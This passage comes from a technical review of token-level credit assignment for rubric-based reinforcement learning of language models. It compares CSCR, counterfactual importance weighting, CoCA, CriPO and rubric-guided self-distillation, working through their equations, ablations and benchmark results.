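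$$\hat A_{it}=A_i+\alpha\,\delta_{it}$$

The tokens of $y_1$ now get advantages of $\alpha\delta_{it}$, which can be positive or negative. The sign comes from the policy's predictions, not from the verdicts, so a phrase that the rubric makes more likely gets extra credit even in a response that fails the criterion. The method is safe only if the direction of a likelihood shift reliably indicates quality.

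### What the shifts measure in mathematics

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested that assumption on mathematics. They generated four solutions to each of 100 problems, then recomputed the token probabilities under two extra prompts. One stated that a verifier had found the final answer correct and praised the reasoning as brilliant. The other stated that the answer was wrong and condemned the reasoning equally strongly. If likelihood shifts reflected correctness, the two prompts should have shifted the likelihoods of most tokens in opposite directions.

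The log-likelihood of 82 to 85 per cent of tokens changed by less than 0.05 under both prompts. Another 8 to 10 per cent of tokens changed by more than 0.05 under both, and 91 to 96 per cent of these changed in the same direction.

He and colleagues also compared the changes across the whole vocabulary. Let $\Delta^+_t$ and $\Delta^-_t$ be the lists of changes in probability at position $t$ under the praising and condemning prompts. The overlap is

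$$1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert\Delta^+_t-\Delta^-_t\rVert_1}{\sum_t\big(\lVert\Delta^+_t\rVert_1+\lVert\Delta^-_t\rVert_1\big)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. If one prompt raises a word's probability by 0.06 and the other raises it by 0.10, the overlap for that word is 1 − 0.04/0.16, or 0.75. If one raises it and the other lowers it, the overlap is zero. The average over the 400 solutions was 0.58. Giving the same solution a positive and then a negative GRPO advantage would produce an overlap of zero.

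Most of the large shifts in likelihood were on words such as "So", "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", which a writer could often replace without changing the argument. The likelihoods of digits and mathematical operators hardly changed.

Part of this pattern may come from how certain the policy is. If a digit follows from the calculation before it and already has a probability of 0.99, its log-likelihood can't rise by more than about 0.01. It could fall, but only if the prompt gave the policy a reason to doubt the digit. So a small shift doesn't show that a token is important, or even that it is unrelated to the prompt. Shifts in the same direction may occur simply because both prompts add a long evaluation of the solution, and any such addition might change how a model starts its sentences.

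### Giving sensitive tokens less credit

He and colleagues conclude that the size of a shift measures sensitivity to the prompt and not a token's value for learning. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), therefore does the opposite of giving extra weight to large shifts. A token's sensitivity $s_{it}$ is the larger of its two absolute shifts. Tokens below 0.05 keep a weight of 1, and for the rest

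$$w_{it}=1-0.2\,\big(1-e^{-10(s_{it}-0.05)}\big)$$

A sensitivity of 0.15 gives a weight of 0.87, and the weight approaches 0.8 as sensitivity becomes very large. The program divides the weights by their average and multiplies $A_i$ by the result, so CSCR, like CoRT, can't change the sign of $A_i$.

The experiments trained two models for 300 steps. The table gives the averages over five sets of competition problems, with 32 responses per problem:

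| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.7 | 69.6 |
| GRPO | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| RLSD | 48.7 | 69.3 |
| RLCSD | 49.5 | 71.5 |
| CSCR | 53.7 | 73.3 |

RLSD is the closest counterpart to CoRT in this table. The correctness of the answer sets the direction of the update, and the size of each token's update depends on how much its likelihood shifts when the policy is shown the true answer. RLSD did worse than plain GRPO with both models. RLCSD contrasts correct and incorrect solutions to isolate the part of the shift that concerns the task, and it gained at most half a point.

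CSCR leads GRPO by 4.7 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. Averaging 32 responses reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the differences between training runs. The smaller model also wrote longer solutions with CSCR, about 11,500 tokens versus roughly 10,000 with GRPO, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain.

He and colleagues also tried raising the weights of sensitive tokens towards 1.2 instead of lowering them towards 0.8. This also beat GRPO, though by less than CSCR did. Part of CSCR's gain may therefore depend little on whether sensitive tokens deserve less credit. When the minimum weight was 0.5 or 0, training collapsed and the reward fell to nearly zero, so a model evidently needs some training signal on connecting words to write coherent solutions.

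The evidence against trusting the direction of a shift is clearer. In another experiment, the policy was given the true answer, and the sign of each large shift replaced the sign of the advantage. This flipped the sign for only 1.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, but the reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero within about 30 updates. The model repeated words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

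### Measuring influence on the final answer

Counterfactual importance weighting changes the response instead of the prompt. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace one passage of a solution with filler tokens and measure how far the log-probability of the final answer falls. For a passage $s$ in reasoning $r$ that leads to answer $a$, the importance is

$$I(s)=\log\pi(a\mid x,r)-\log\pi(a\mid x,r_{-s})$$

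where $r_{-s}$ is the reasoning with the passage masked. The program rescales the importances within each solution to weights between 0.5 and 4. Their controls assign the weights in reverse order or at random. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, averaged over three seeds:

| Weights | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By importance | 84.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Uniform | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
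| Random | 82.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| Reversed | 81.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Importance weighting scored highest and reversed weighting lowest for every model, so it matters which tokens get the credit. The gain over uniform weights was only 0.8 to 1.1 points, and at the end of training it was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B. The importance weights don't average 1, so they also make the updates larger, but the random weights do too and brought no consistent benefit.

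The results are consistent with He and colleagues' view that calculations matter more than connecting phrases. Chains of equations appeared in 28 per cent of the most important passages and 2.5 per cent of the least important. But the measure is imperfect, since longer passages score higher, and in one worked example the phrase "Break down the problem step by step" ranked third of nine, above the final subtraction. Importance also differs from correctness, since passages in wrong solutions scored slightly higher on average than those in correct ones.

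The method took 32 to 74 per cent more training time and showed no benefit on a programming test. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because a program has no single short answer whose probability could drop when a passage is masked. Most rubric tasks also lack such an answer. A version for rubrics would have to mask each passage and have the judge score the response again.

### Why the advice differs

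CoRT and CSCR disagree partly because their tasks are graded differently. In mathematics, only the final answer counts, so "Therefore" and "So" are interchangeable. But in instruction following, the criteria are often about wording. If a prompt bans the word "therefore", a large shift on that word is the signal needed to assign credit.

The added information also differs, because a criterion describes what the response should contain, while praise for a whole solution doesn't identify a good step. Further tests by He and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. When the two prompts only stated whether the answer was right, 5 to 6 per cent of the large probability changes reversed direction between them. When the prompts contained a correct and an incorrect worked solution, 19 to 21 per cent did. Even then, about 64 per cent kept the same direction, so detailed information makes the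 shifts more specific but doesn't make their direction reliable.

These differences don't settle the matter for medicine and science, where criteria concern content more than wording. When Zhu and colleagues used the signed likelihood ratio of each sampled token inside CoCA, the average score fell to 54.2 per cent, below the untrained model. But a measure based on the whole predicted distribution gave their best results and agreed well with annotated passages. So how useful a shift is also depends on how a method measures it. *Beyond Entropy* contrasts a model's predictions in a related way and claims a theoretical reason why the disagreement it measures reliably indicates whether a token is correct. A direct test of the two recommendations would be to train on the same rubrics with slightly raised and slightly lowered weights for sensitive tokens, as He and colleagues did in mathematics.

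## CoCA: a separate credit for each criterion

CoCA (October 2026), short for criterion-aware credit assignment, compares the policy's predictions with and without a criterion, much as CoRT does. It uses the comparison only to find which part of the response the criterion concerns. The verdicts on that criterion then determine whether training makes that part more or less likely. Because CoCA assigns credit separately for each criterion, training can reinforce one passage of a response and discourage another.

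### From verdicts to token advantages

Zhu and colleagues start from the criterion credits $A_{ij}$, which add up to the overall advantage $A_i$. For each response, the program does the following:

1. It selects the $k$ criteria with the largest credits in absolute value and ignores any with zero credit. The main experiments use $k=2$. Call the selected set $K_i$.
2. It appends one selected criterion to the user's message. If the criterion has a positive weight, the added text instructs the policy to satisfy it. If the weight is negative, the text tells the policy not to make that mistake.
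3. It runs the finished response through the policy again with this longer prompt. At each position this gives $q_{ijt}$, the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Without the criterion, the probabilities are $p_{it}$.
4. It measures how far the two predictions differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$d_{ijt}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{it}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{ijt}\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_{it}+q_{ijt})$$

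5. It converts the divergences into relevance weights that average 1 over the response:

$$w_{ijt}=T_i\,\frac{e^{\beta d_{ijt}}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_{iju}}}$$

6. It distributes the selected credits by these weights and spreads the others evenly:

$$\hat A_{it}=\sum_{j\in K_i}w_{ijt}A_{ij}+\sum_{j\notin K_i}A_{ij}$$

In step 4, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ (about 0.69) when they have no token in common. It is never negative, so it shows that a criterion changed the prediction but not in which direction.

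The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the tokens with the largest divergence. At $\beta=0$ every weight is 1, so CoCA becomes uniform broadcast. For any $\beta$, the tokens' shares of criterion $j$ average $A_{ij}$, and their advantages average $A_i$ over the response. A criterion that every response fails is inactive and has zero credit, so CoCA, unlike RTT, gets no training signal from it.

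### The four-response example with token weights

Take $y_3$ again, with credits of +0.25, +0.15 and −0.10. Suppose this time that tokens 1–4 determine the verdict on criterion 1, tokens 5–8 the verdict on criterion 2 and tokens 9–10 the verdict on criterion 3. With $k=2$, CoCA redistributes the credits for criteria 1 and 2. Ideal weights would be 2.5 on the four relevant tokens and zero elsewhere:

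| Tokens | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2.5 × 0.25 = +0.625 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.525 |
| 5–8 | 0 | 2.5 × 0.15 = +0.375 | −0.10 | +0.275 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The mean advantage is still +0.30, the same value that uniform broadcast gives each of the ten tokens. But training now makes the two tokens that failed criterion 3 less likely. Their advantage would be −0.5 with $k=3$ but +0.05 with $k=1$, which has the wrong sign.

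The response $y_1$ had no effect under the standard method, but it now affects training. If its tokens have the same layout, they get +0.525, −0.475 and −0.10, which still add up to zero over the response.

In practice, every token gets some weight because the exponential is never zero, so some of the credit for criteria 1 and 2 reaches tokens 9–10 of $y_3$. The divergence can't exceed 0.69, which means a token can have at most 32 times the weight of another when $\beta=5$, and at most 8 times when $\beta=3$. The advantage of tokens 9–10 becomes negative only if the relevant tokens have more than 8.5 times the weight of the others, which is impossible at $\beta=3$. If CoCA also redistributed criterion 3, a ratio of about 3.1 would be enough. Setting $k=2$ saves computation but makes it harder to discourage the passage that caused a minor failure.

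Even a large change in the prediction can produce a modest weight. In the earlier example, a rule against the word "ride" lowers its probability from 0.30 to 0.02 and raises the probability of "trip" from 0.15 to 0.45. If both changes occur at the same position and we group all other words together, the divergence is 0.11. At $\beta=5$, that position has 1.8 times the weight of a position the rule doesn't affect.

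### Why the chosen word doesn't affect the divergence

The divergence at a position depends on the text before it, not on the token the policy sampled there, so it avoids most of the bias in the earlier example of "also" and "moreover". A log-ratio for the sampled token would favour one of the two words. Scaling the weights to average 1 brings back some of the bias, but in a long response one word usually changes the total only slightly.

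Comparing whole predictions also helps with omissions. Suppose a medical answer leaves out a warning that could have followed the recommended dose. With the criterion in the prompt, a word such as "However" becomes more likely at that point, so the divergence is high even though the word the policy wrote is harmless. RTT's labels mark no tokens in this case, but CoCA's negative credit makes the written word less likely and leaves more probability for the alternatives. This correction is indirect, because it doesn't specifically favour the missing warning.

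### Proposition 3

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on $\beta$, this weighting puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than uniform broadcast does. Let $\mathcal T_{ij}$ be the tokens that are truly relevant to criterion $j$. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be their average divergence minus the average for the other tokens, and $b_{ij}$ the difference between the highest and lowest divergence in the response. If $\Delta_{ij}>0$ and

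$$0<\beta<\frac{8\Delta_{ij}}{b_{ij}^2}$$

then for each selected criterion

$$\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t\notin\mathcal T_{ij}}\big|w_{ijt}A_{ij}\big|<|A_{ij}|\left(1-\frac{|\mathcal T_{ij}|}{T_i}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the credit that irrelevant tokens receive under uniform broadcast.

The proof compares the average of $e^{\beta d}$ in the two sets of tokens, because the relevant tokens receive more than their uniform share if their average is higher. By Jensen's inequality, the relevant tokens' average is at least $e^{\beta\mu}$, where $\mu$ is their mean divergence. A few high values can raise the irrelevant tokens' average above $e^{\beta\mu'}$, where $\mu'$ is their mean divergence, but by a factor of at most $e^{\beta^2b^2/8}$. The relevant tokens therefore have the higher average whenever $\beta\Delta>\beta^2b^2/8$, which gives the condition.

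The upper limit on $\beta$ matters because a single outlier can receive most of the credit. Suppose four relevant tokens each have a divergence of 0.12 and, of six irrelevant tokens, five have zero and one has 0.6. The relevant tokens have the higher mean divergence, 0.12 against 0.10. But at $\beta=5$ the irrelevant tokens receive 77 per cent of the credit, compared with 60 per cent under uniform broadcast. The proposition guarantees an improvement here only for $\beta$ below 0.44.

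The experiments support the requirement that $\Delta_{ij}$ be positive, but Zhu and colleagues give no figures for $b_{ij}$, so we don't know how often their settings meet the limit. With the widest possible range, $\beta=5$ meets it if the mean gap is above 0.30, and $\beta=3$ meets it if the gap is above 0.18. With smaller gaps, whether these values meet the limit depends on the range. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger $\beta$ may also work. The proposition covers only where the credit goes and doesn't show that the policy improves.

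### Comparison with the standard method

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B separately on RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science for 400 steps, with eight responses per prompt and gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Besides the benchmarks already described, the tests included LLMEval-Med, a set of 667 clinical questions, and ResearchQA, which has research questions with criteria taken from survey articles. The last column gives the gain when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash marked the same responses:

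| Benchmark | Untrained | Standard method | CoCA | Gain over standard | Gain, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaR-Medicine | 54.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | +4.8 | +4.9 |
| HealthBench | 41.9 | 47.5 | 54.3 | +6.8 | +5.8 |
| LLMEval-Med | 51.1 | 55.4 | 61.8 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| MedQA | 72.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| RaR-Science | 67.6 | 72.4 | 74.2 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| ResearchQA | 50.7 | 56.6 | 59.6 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
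| GPQA-Diamond | 49.7 | 51.6 | 54.4 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Average | 55.3 | 60.3 | 64.5 | +4.2 | +3.4 |

CoCA gained an average of 5.5 points in medicine and 2.5 in science. Scoring with the second judge reduced the overall gain by less than a point, so the result doesn't depend mainly on the preferences of the judge used in training. The largest change was on LLMEval-Med, where each response gets a single pass or fail and the score depends on how strict the judge is. Scores on MedQA and GPQA-Diamond, which are multiple-choice tests, were the same under both judges.

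Differences between training runs can't explain the average gain. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.17 points for CoCA and 0.24 for the standard method. Zhu and colleagues report this spread only for these two methods with Qwen3-8B. The 2.8-point gain on GPQA-Diamond deserves more caution because the test has 198 questions, so the gain corresponds to between five and six of them. Zhu and colleagues averaged eight responses per question, and the score varied by only about half a point between seeds. But every run used the same questions, so this stability doesn't show that the gain would carry over to other questions.

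CoCA also did better than the standard method in the earlier comparison of individual criteria before and after training:

| | Standard method | CoCA |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: failed criteria that training corrected | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Medicine: met criteria that the trained model failed | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Science: failed criteria that training corrected | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Science: met criteria that the trained model failed | 9.5% | 7.6% |

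New failures fell by a fifth in both domains. We would expect this if the standard method sometimes discourages passages that already meet a criterion. The drop isn't conclusive evidence, because a model that is more likely to meet every criterion, for whatever reason, would also have fewer random failures.

### Other models and competing methods

With the smaller Qwen3-4B, CoCA averaged 58.0 per cent, 4.1 points above the standard method's 53.9. With Olmo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a model from a different family, it averaged 41.5 per cent, only 1.3 points above the standard method's 40.2, though it was still ahead on all seven benchmarks. The relevance weights come from the policy's own reaction to a criterion, so a model that responds less specifically to instructions may benefit less, but Zhu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

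HeRL was the strongest competing method with Qwen3-8B, averaging 61.4. HeRL shows the policy its failed responses and the criteria they missed, then has it try again. A related method, RuscaRL, places parts of the rubric in the prompt while the policy writes its training responses. RuscaRL averaged 56.9, below the standard method.

In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order. With Qwen3-4B and the same two training sets, RuscaRL averaged 71.2 per cent and standard GRPO 69.1. The two papers share three authors but use different judges and test sets. The test sets don't explain the reversal, because RuscaRL still trails GRPO by about three points in CoCA's results on the five benchmarks the papers share. CoCA's lead over particular competitors may therefore depend heavily on how the experimenters set those competitors up. Zhu and colleagues also didn't include RaR-Implicit,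 the stronger variant in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

### What happens when parts of CoCA change

To find out what the gain depends on, Zhu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The scores are averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| CoCA | 64.5 |
| Selects the two criteria with the largest rubric weights | 63.2 |
| One shared set of token weights, applied to the overall advantage | 61.7 |
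| Reverse KL divergence as the relevance measure | 61.7 |
| Selects two criteria at random | 61.4 |
| Uniform token weights (the standard method) | 60.3 |
| Forward KL divergence as the relevance measure | 59.2 |
| No training | 55.3 |
| Signed log-ratio as the relevance measure | 54.2 |
| Token weights moved to random positions | 53.1 |

Token weights shared across criteria, similar to CoRT's, achieve a third of CoCA's gain. The rest comes from giving each criterion its own credit and token weights.

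Assigning the weights to random positions gave worse results than giving every token the same credit. The model trained this way scored below the untrained model on six of the seven benchmarks.

If most of the weights were close to 1, moving them would change little. Because the drop is this large, the real weights must be much more uneven than in the "ride" example, at least at some positions. Zhu and colleagues don't report the distribution of the weights, although it would show how much the method depends on a small number of tokens.

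### Why the signed log-ratio failed

In the version with the signed log-ratio, a token's relevance was $\log q_{ijt}(y_{it})-\log p_{it}(y_{it})$, the change in the log-probability of the token that the policy wrote. This gives high weights to words that the criterion makes more likely. If a criterion forbids the word "ride" and a response contains it, the credit for that criterion is negative, but "ride" has the lowest relevance and so receives the least blame.

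The scale of the log-ratio may be just as damaging. If "trip" becomes three times as likely with the criterion in the prompt, its log-ratio is 1.1. At $\beta=5$, it gets 243 times the weight of an unaffected token, compared with at most 32 times under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Zhu and colleagues mention no separate choice of $\beta$ for this version, so it's unclear whether the sign or the extreme weights caused the failure. The result also doesn't rule out other uses of the signal. For example, *Using Experience Twice* adds it to the advantage with an adjustable coefficient.

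The same problem affects the comparison with the two KL divergences, which have no upper limit. Forward KL did worse than uniform weights, but both KL divergences might have done better with a smaller $\beta$. The experiment therefore supports the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a practical choice but doesn't show that it identifies relevant tokens best.

### How many criteria to redistribute

Redistributing only the largest credit raised the average by 4.4 points in medicine and 1.7 in science. Redistributing the credits for all criteria gained only 0.5 points in medicine and 0.3 in science over redistributing them for two. This fits the earlier estimate that only about three criteria per group carry any credit, and it means CoCA needs at most two extra forward passes per response.

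Choosing criteria by their rubric weights lowered the score by 1.3 points, and choosing at random lowered it by 3.1. An important criterion may carry little credit in a particular group because nearly all responses meet it. If the random choice includes inactive criteria, which make up most of the rubric, it often selects one with no credit to redistribute, and the 3.1-point drop mainly reflects that CoCA redistributed fewer credits.

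Zhu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 5 in medicine and 3 in science for the main comparison because these values gave the best average scores in each domain. Those averages appear to come from the same benchmarks as the main comparison, so some of the reported gain may reflect tuning to these tests. A developer working in a new domain would have to search for a value again.

### Does the divergence find the right passage?

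To check the relevance weights directly, Zhu and colleagues sampled 500 criterion-response pairs in each domain. GPT-6 Astra marked the words in each response that were relevant to the criterion, including headings and transitions that introduced relevant content. The researchers reviewed 100 pairs per domain by hand but don't report how often they agreed with the annotations.

In 988 of the 1,000 pairs, the average divergence was higher on the marked words than on the rest of the response. The size of the difference varied considerably:

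| Average divergence on marked words, compared with the rest | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| At least 1.5 times as high | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| At least twice as high | 47.0% | 61.6% |
| At least three times as high | 19.2% | 31.6% |

The divergence is therefore almost always higher on the marked words than on the rest, but in about half of the medical pairs it averages less than twice as high. The ratio doesn't determine how much credit moves, because the softmax depends on the differences between divergences. If every relevant token had a divergence of 0.10 and every other token 0.05, each relevant token would have only 28 per cent more weight than each of the others at $\beta=5$. With divergences of 0.40 and 0.20, which have the same ratio, it would have 2.7 times the weight.

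The check is less informative when a response leaves out what a criterion requires, because no words express the missing content and there may be nothing to mark. Zhu and colleagues don't report separate results for met and failed criteria.

Other evidence suggests that large changes in prediction often fall on words and symbols with little content. Xia and colleagues prompted the policy to revise a response so that it no longer met a criterion, and selected the tokens whose probability fell below 0.1. These are the 8,497 tokens they found in responses to the RaR-Medicine test questions:

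| Kind of token | Share |
|---|---|
| Formatting, punctuation and line breaks | 44.3% |
| Subject-matter words, such as "liver" or "therapy" | 21.5% |
| Connecting words | 17.1% |
| Articles, prepositions and similar words | 15.4% |
| Numbers and option letters | 1.6% |

This resembles what He and colleagues found in mathematics, where the full stop and the word "The" were among the tokens most often affected by a change in the prompt. Such tokens can still matter in a medical answer. A line break may be where the policy either begins a warning or moves on to another topic, and changing the line break's probability then changes whether the warning appears. CoCA's check doesn't show how often this happens, because it counts a heading or transition as relevant along with the content it introduces.

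### A simpler correction for discouraged criteria

Xia and colleagues use the tokens they locate to correct conflicts in which a criterion is suppressed. They call a criterion suppressed if the advantages of the responses that meet it add up to a negative number, or to zero when no more than half of the group meets it. In the four-response example, criterion 3 is suppressed because the responses that meet it are $y_2$, whose advantage is zero, and $y_4$, whose advantage is negative.

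CriPO changes only responses with a negative advantage. If other responses with positive advantages already support the suppressed criteria, the located tokens get an advantage of zero. Otherwise they get +0.1. CriPO divides by the standard deviation, so $y_4$ would start with an advantage of −1.41. The tokens behind criterion 3 would then change to +0.1, and the rest of the response would stay the same. CoCA calculates the size of the correction from the criterion's weight and verdicts, and also corrects responses with positive advantages.

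Adding this correction to the rest of CriPO reduced the share of test questions with a suppressed criterion from 25.1 to 22.7 per cent in medicine and from 5.6 to 5.1 per cent in science, so most such conflicts remained. Some are unavoidable when the responses in a group do well on different criteria, because the measure uses the overall advantage.

### Training cost and longer answers

CoCA's extra forward passes take little time. On eight A100 processors, a training step in medicine took 349 seconds with CoCA and 336 with the standard method, an increase of 3.8 per cent. Writing the responses and judging them took 85.7 per cent of CoCA's time. After 12.1 hours, CoCA scored 49.2 per cent on the medical validation questions, above the standard method's best score, which took 35.0 hours to reach. At the end of training, CoCA scored 55.6 per cent and the standard method 47.8 per cent.

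CoCA reduced the randomness of the policy's token choices more slowly than the standard method did, and kept it higher to the end. *Rubrics to Tokens* reported the opposite for RTT, so token-level credit doesn't always make randomness fall faster.

In medicine, where the gains were largest, CoCA's responses became substantially longer than the standard method's. In science, they were shorter in the second half of training while the reward kept rising, so CoCA doesn't always need longer answers to improve. The extra length in medicine is still a concern because CoCA keeps the weighted sum as its reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on such a sum can raise coverage while making medical advice less appropriate, and Zhu and colleagues don't measure appropriateness separately.

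## Self-distillation: using the rubric as a hint to the model

CoCA runs each response through the policy again with a criterion in the prompt, but uses only the size of the change in the predictions. Self-distillation trains the policy to reproduce the changed predictions without the rubric. The teacher is the model with the rubric in its prompt as a hint, and the student is the same model with only the question. Every token provides a training signal, and the basic version doesn't use a judge to score the response.

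### A teacher that has read the rubric

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, start from how much the hint helps. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33 per cent on medical questions without the rubric in its prompt and 78 per cent with it. Across four models and two domains, the gain was 31 to 46 points. Their method, RGSD, tries to pass some of this gain on to a model that never sees the rubric. For each question:

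1. The student writes one response $y$ from the question alone.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the question, the text of the criteria and an instruction to address them without mentioning them. The program runs the student's response through this teacher, which gives a prediction $q_t$ for the next token at every position.
3. The program compares $q_t$ with the student's own prediction $p_t$ and adjusts the student to reduce

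$$L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{JS}}^{\mathrm{clip}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

This loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which CoCA uses to measure relevance. Clipping at 0.05 limits how much a large difference can contribute. To save memory, the program compares only the 128 tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probabilities. The teacher stays fixed throughout training.

*Rethinking Reward Supervision*, by Gu, Chen and colleagues, also appeared in June 2026 and proposes rubric-conditioned self-distillation. Zhu and colleagues group it with RGSD as a method that trains a policy to match a version of itself that is given the rubric.

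### Similar scores without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues trained four policies on RubricHub, a collection of questions with rubrics, and compared RGSD with GRPO. The table gives the gain over the untrained model in points, with GRPO first and RGSD second:

| Policy | RubricHub, medicine | HealthBench | RubricHub, science | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 / 8.0 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 11.3 / 10.6 |
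| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 / 11.9 | 9.4 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 9.7 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.3 / 7.5 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.5 / 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 / 7.9 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 3.2 |

RGSD gained an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Each method won eight of the sixteen comparisons, GRPO mostly with the Qwen2.5 models and RGSD mostly with the Qwen3 models. Nearly all the runs used a single seed, so Rezaei and colleagues treat differences below one point as ties.

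RGSD's main saving over GRPO is in judge calls. GRPO generated 16 responses per question in each of five passes through the data, which required 80 judge calls per question, or about 1.0 million in total for medicine and 1.6 million for science. RGSD generated one response per question per pass and used no judge calls during training. It still needs a rubric for every question, and GPT-5.4 graded the responses in the final tests.

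The comparison also depends on GRPO's judge. RGSD can replace a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with little loss in performance, but it can't always replace a strong one. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, GRPO matched RGSD on RubricHub's medical questions (36.7 per cent against 36.8, with Qwen2.5-7B) and beat it on the science questions (39.2 against 35.9).

With the Qwen2.5 models, RGSD also gave shorter answers than GRPO, whose answers were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long at the best-scoring point in training. To see what the extra text contained, Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract and check the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench answers. By the end of training, GRPO had added about 10 correct claims and 12.5 false ones per answer, whereas RGSD had added 5.6 correct and 4.1 false. GPT-5.4 checked the claims from memory, so the exact counts are uncertain.

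### What the hint gives away

The student acquired only part of the teacher's advantage, roughly 20 per cent in medicine and 11 per cent in science. These fractions are approximate because the teacher's and student's scores come from different questions and judges. A likely reason for the shortfall is that a rubric contains answers as well as advice. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, includes the dose to recommend, about 150 mEq. The student can learn to start with a reduced dose, but on a new question it has to work out the number itself. It may also learn to state a precise number even when it can't work one out, which would fit the rise in RGSD's false claims.

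When the teacher model reasons before answering, its reasoning often mentions the hint. With the rubric in its prompt, Qwen3-4B referred to it in the reasoning for 70 per cent of 4,000 medical responses, despite being told not to. In one example, it went through all 30 criteria by number. Without the rubric, fewer than 1 per cent of responses included such references. A student that copied this reasoning would refer to criteria it had never seen, so RGSD leaves the reasoning out of the loss and trains only on the final answer. Leaving it out raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

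A sample answer written with the rubric's help was a weaker hint than the rubric itself. With Qwen2.5-7B, the medical score was 34.0 per cent using the sample answer and 36.8 per cent using the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a single answer may omit some criteria and have its own quirks of style.

### A better teacher can lower the reward

Zhu and colleagues object that a teacher can give better answers and still be a bad model to imitate. Their Proposition 2 considers a single choice of token. Let $p(a)$ be the student's probability for token $a$, $q(a)$ the teacher's, and $R(a)$ the reward. The difference between them is

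$$r(a)=\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the reverse KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. The step uses the natural gradient, which measures distance by the change in the predictions instead of the change in the model's parameters. It multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. The expected reward then changes by

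$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(R(a),r(a)\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

Under the student's probabilities, the covariance is positive if the tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does tend to have higher rewards. A teacher with a higher expected reward doesn't guarantee this, as a counterexample with three possible actions shows. The last column is the result of a step with $\eta=0.1$:

| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
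|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.549 |
| Expected reward | | 11/40 = 0.275 | 13/40 = 0.325 | 0.257 |

The teacher is six times as likely as the student to choose the best action, but that action starts out so rare that even fast growth adds only 0.014 to its probability. The middle action loses 0.063, most of which goes to the worst action.

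If the student continued until it matched the teacher exactly, it would reach the higher reward of 0.325. But its reward would first fall to about 0.23, and would return to its starting value only after the student had covered four-fifths of the distance in log-probability. A student that can't see the rubric may never get that far.

The example also depends on the loss and the optimiser. With forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the teacher's distribution, a small natural-gradient step moves every probability straight towards the teacher's, so the reward rises to about 0.280. An ordinary gradient step on the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, would still lower the reward. Proposition 2 therefore shows that imitating the teacher can lower the reward, but not how often it does.

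Zhu and colleagues measured how often distillation and the verdicts push a token's prediction in opposite directions for a given criterion. The two disagreed in 49.0 per cent of cases in medicine and 48.8 per cent in science. Unrelated signals would disagree about half the time, so the figures suggest that the direction of distillation's push is largely unrelated to the verdicts rather than consistently opposed to them.

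### Distillation in the CoCA experiments

The effect on scores was clearly negative. Zhu and colleagues tested distillation alone and as an addition to the standard method. These are averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, second judge | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.3 | 56.4 | 49.9 | 34.8 |
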